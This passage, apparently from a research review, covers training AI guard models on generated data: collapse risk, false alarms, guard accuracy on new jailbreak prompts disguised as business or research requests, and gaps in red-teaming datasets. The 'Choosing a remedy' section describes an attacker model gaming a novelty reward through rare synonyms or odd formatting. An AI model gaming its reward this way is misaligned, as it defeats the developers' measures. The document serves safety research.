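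Nobody has found one safe proportion of human data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models kept their performance for one to three rounds when 10% to 20% of the data was generated, and did worse as the share rose towards 50%. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) proves that when developers collect new real data in every round, collapse does not occur if that data has enough weight in training. It also proves that pooling real and generated data without weights is never the best choice. In the statistical model of *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), accumulating data across rounds cannot make later models better.

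Most of this work concerns general training over many rounds, whereas a safety pipeline may run only once, from a teacher that learned mainly from human text. Total collapse is therefore unlikely for one safety dataset. Losing rare attacks is a more realistic concern, particularly in pipelines that use each round's successes as the next round's examples. Keeping the human-written seeds in every round is an easy safeguard, but only new human data can add tactics people invented after the seeds were written.

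### Generated prompts and real users

The most direct evidence of how guard models trained on generated data handle prompts from real users concerns false alarms. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers largely on generated data. The prototype blocked far too much real traffic, but a later version blocked very little. Generated data can evidently prepare a classifier for ordinary users, but the team had to measure real traffic to find out whether it had. Refusal rates on ordinary traffic are also weak evidence of how many real attacks a classifier misses.

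Public tests based on real conversations help somewhat. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), ToxicChat contains 10,166 labelled samples from users' conversations with the chatbot Vicuna, and another collection has 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites. But these tests lose some of their value when developers train on similar data, as HaloGuard's developers did with ToxicChat.

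Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a large drop in accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. The study tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study, many of which presented harmful requests as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models had a gap of only 6.5 percentage points.

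The public set included 500 jailbreaks from real users, so this is not a comparison of generated and real prompts. Young suspects that the guard models had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a guard model that tended to answer "safe" would score lower on the new prompts even if it had memorised nothing.

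Model-generated wording does not always change how models respond. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and a moderation tool still classified 184 of the rewrites as harmful. The models under test responded similarly to the originals and the rewrites. But people had already chosen the subjects of these posts, so the experiment did not test which subjects a teacher would have left out.

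Real prompts are not always better training data. In TRIDENT's main comparison, the student trained on real WildChat requests failed 17% of the time, while students trained on four other sets of prompts failed 7% to 13% of the time. The same pipeline wrote the training answers for all five sets. However, the tests consisted mostly of written or generated attacks, and one test used TRIDENT's own prompts. The students might have ranked differently on new requests from real users.

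Some people's experiences are missing from both kinds of data. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets and reviewed earlier research. Institutions in the Global North make most of these datasets, and most of the prompts are in English. The review warns that harms to LGBTQ+ people, young people and migrants may go unexamined if no prompts reflect their experiences. An earlier study of dialect found that models made harsher criminal judgments about speakers of African-American English than about speakers of Standard American English.

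Translation does not fill these gaps, because a translated prompt still describes a harm that someone thought of in English. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also note that red teams usually imagine a malicious user trying to break the system. A teacher told to imagine this user will write more attacks, but the instruction doesn't lead it to write everyday questions that a model answers in a demeaning way.

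### Choosing a remedy

An attacker model can easily earn a reward for diversity without varying the substance of its attacks. If the reward penalizes repeated wording, the attacker can use rare synonyms, another language or strange formatting while keeping the same request and tactic. Self-BLEU would fall, and embedding similarity might fall too. The student would get practice with odd text, which has some value if attackers use it, but it wouldn't learn about any new kind of harm. TriPlay-RL's separate check on meaning doesn't prevent this, because it only checks that each attack keeps its seed's aim.

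The developer can make a novelty reward harder to game by rewarding novelty only when an attack succeeds and keeps its intent, and by counting tactics and harms separately from wording. But if the reward uses a list of tactics, the model will optimize for that list too, so it is safer to keep one measure of variety out of training and use it only for checking.

Changing the defenders that the attacker trains against has better support. Defenders that adapted during training increased variety in both Self-RedTeam and TriPlay-RL, and using several defenders helped GPT-Red, all without rewarding the attacker for variety. However, this costs more because the developer has to train and run more models. It also mainly varies how the attacker asks, while the seeds still largely determine what it asks for.

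New subjects have to come from outside the loop, either from a more detailed policy or from people. WildJailbreak's tactics came from real users, and models recombined them. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that Mixtral and GPT-4 rewrote plain harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each, and that 82,728 attacks remained after filtering. Choosing tactics at random prevents the teacher from always using the same tactic. *HaloGuard 1.0* similarly varies the teacher's phrasing by imitating real prompts.

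Developers can test any of these remedies by training two students on the same number of examples, one with data generated using the remedy and the other with data generated without it. They can then attack both students with tactics and subjects from a source that neither dataset used. They should also test harmless prompts in the same unusual styles, to check that the students have not learned to refuse anything strange.
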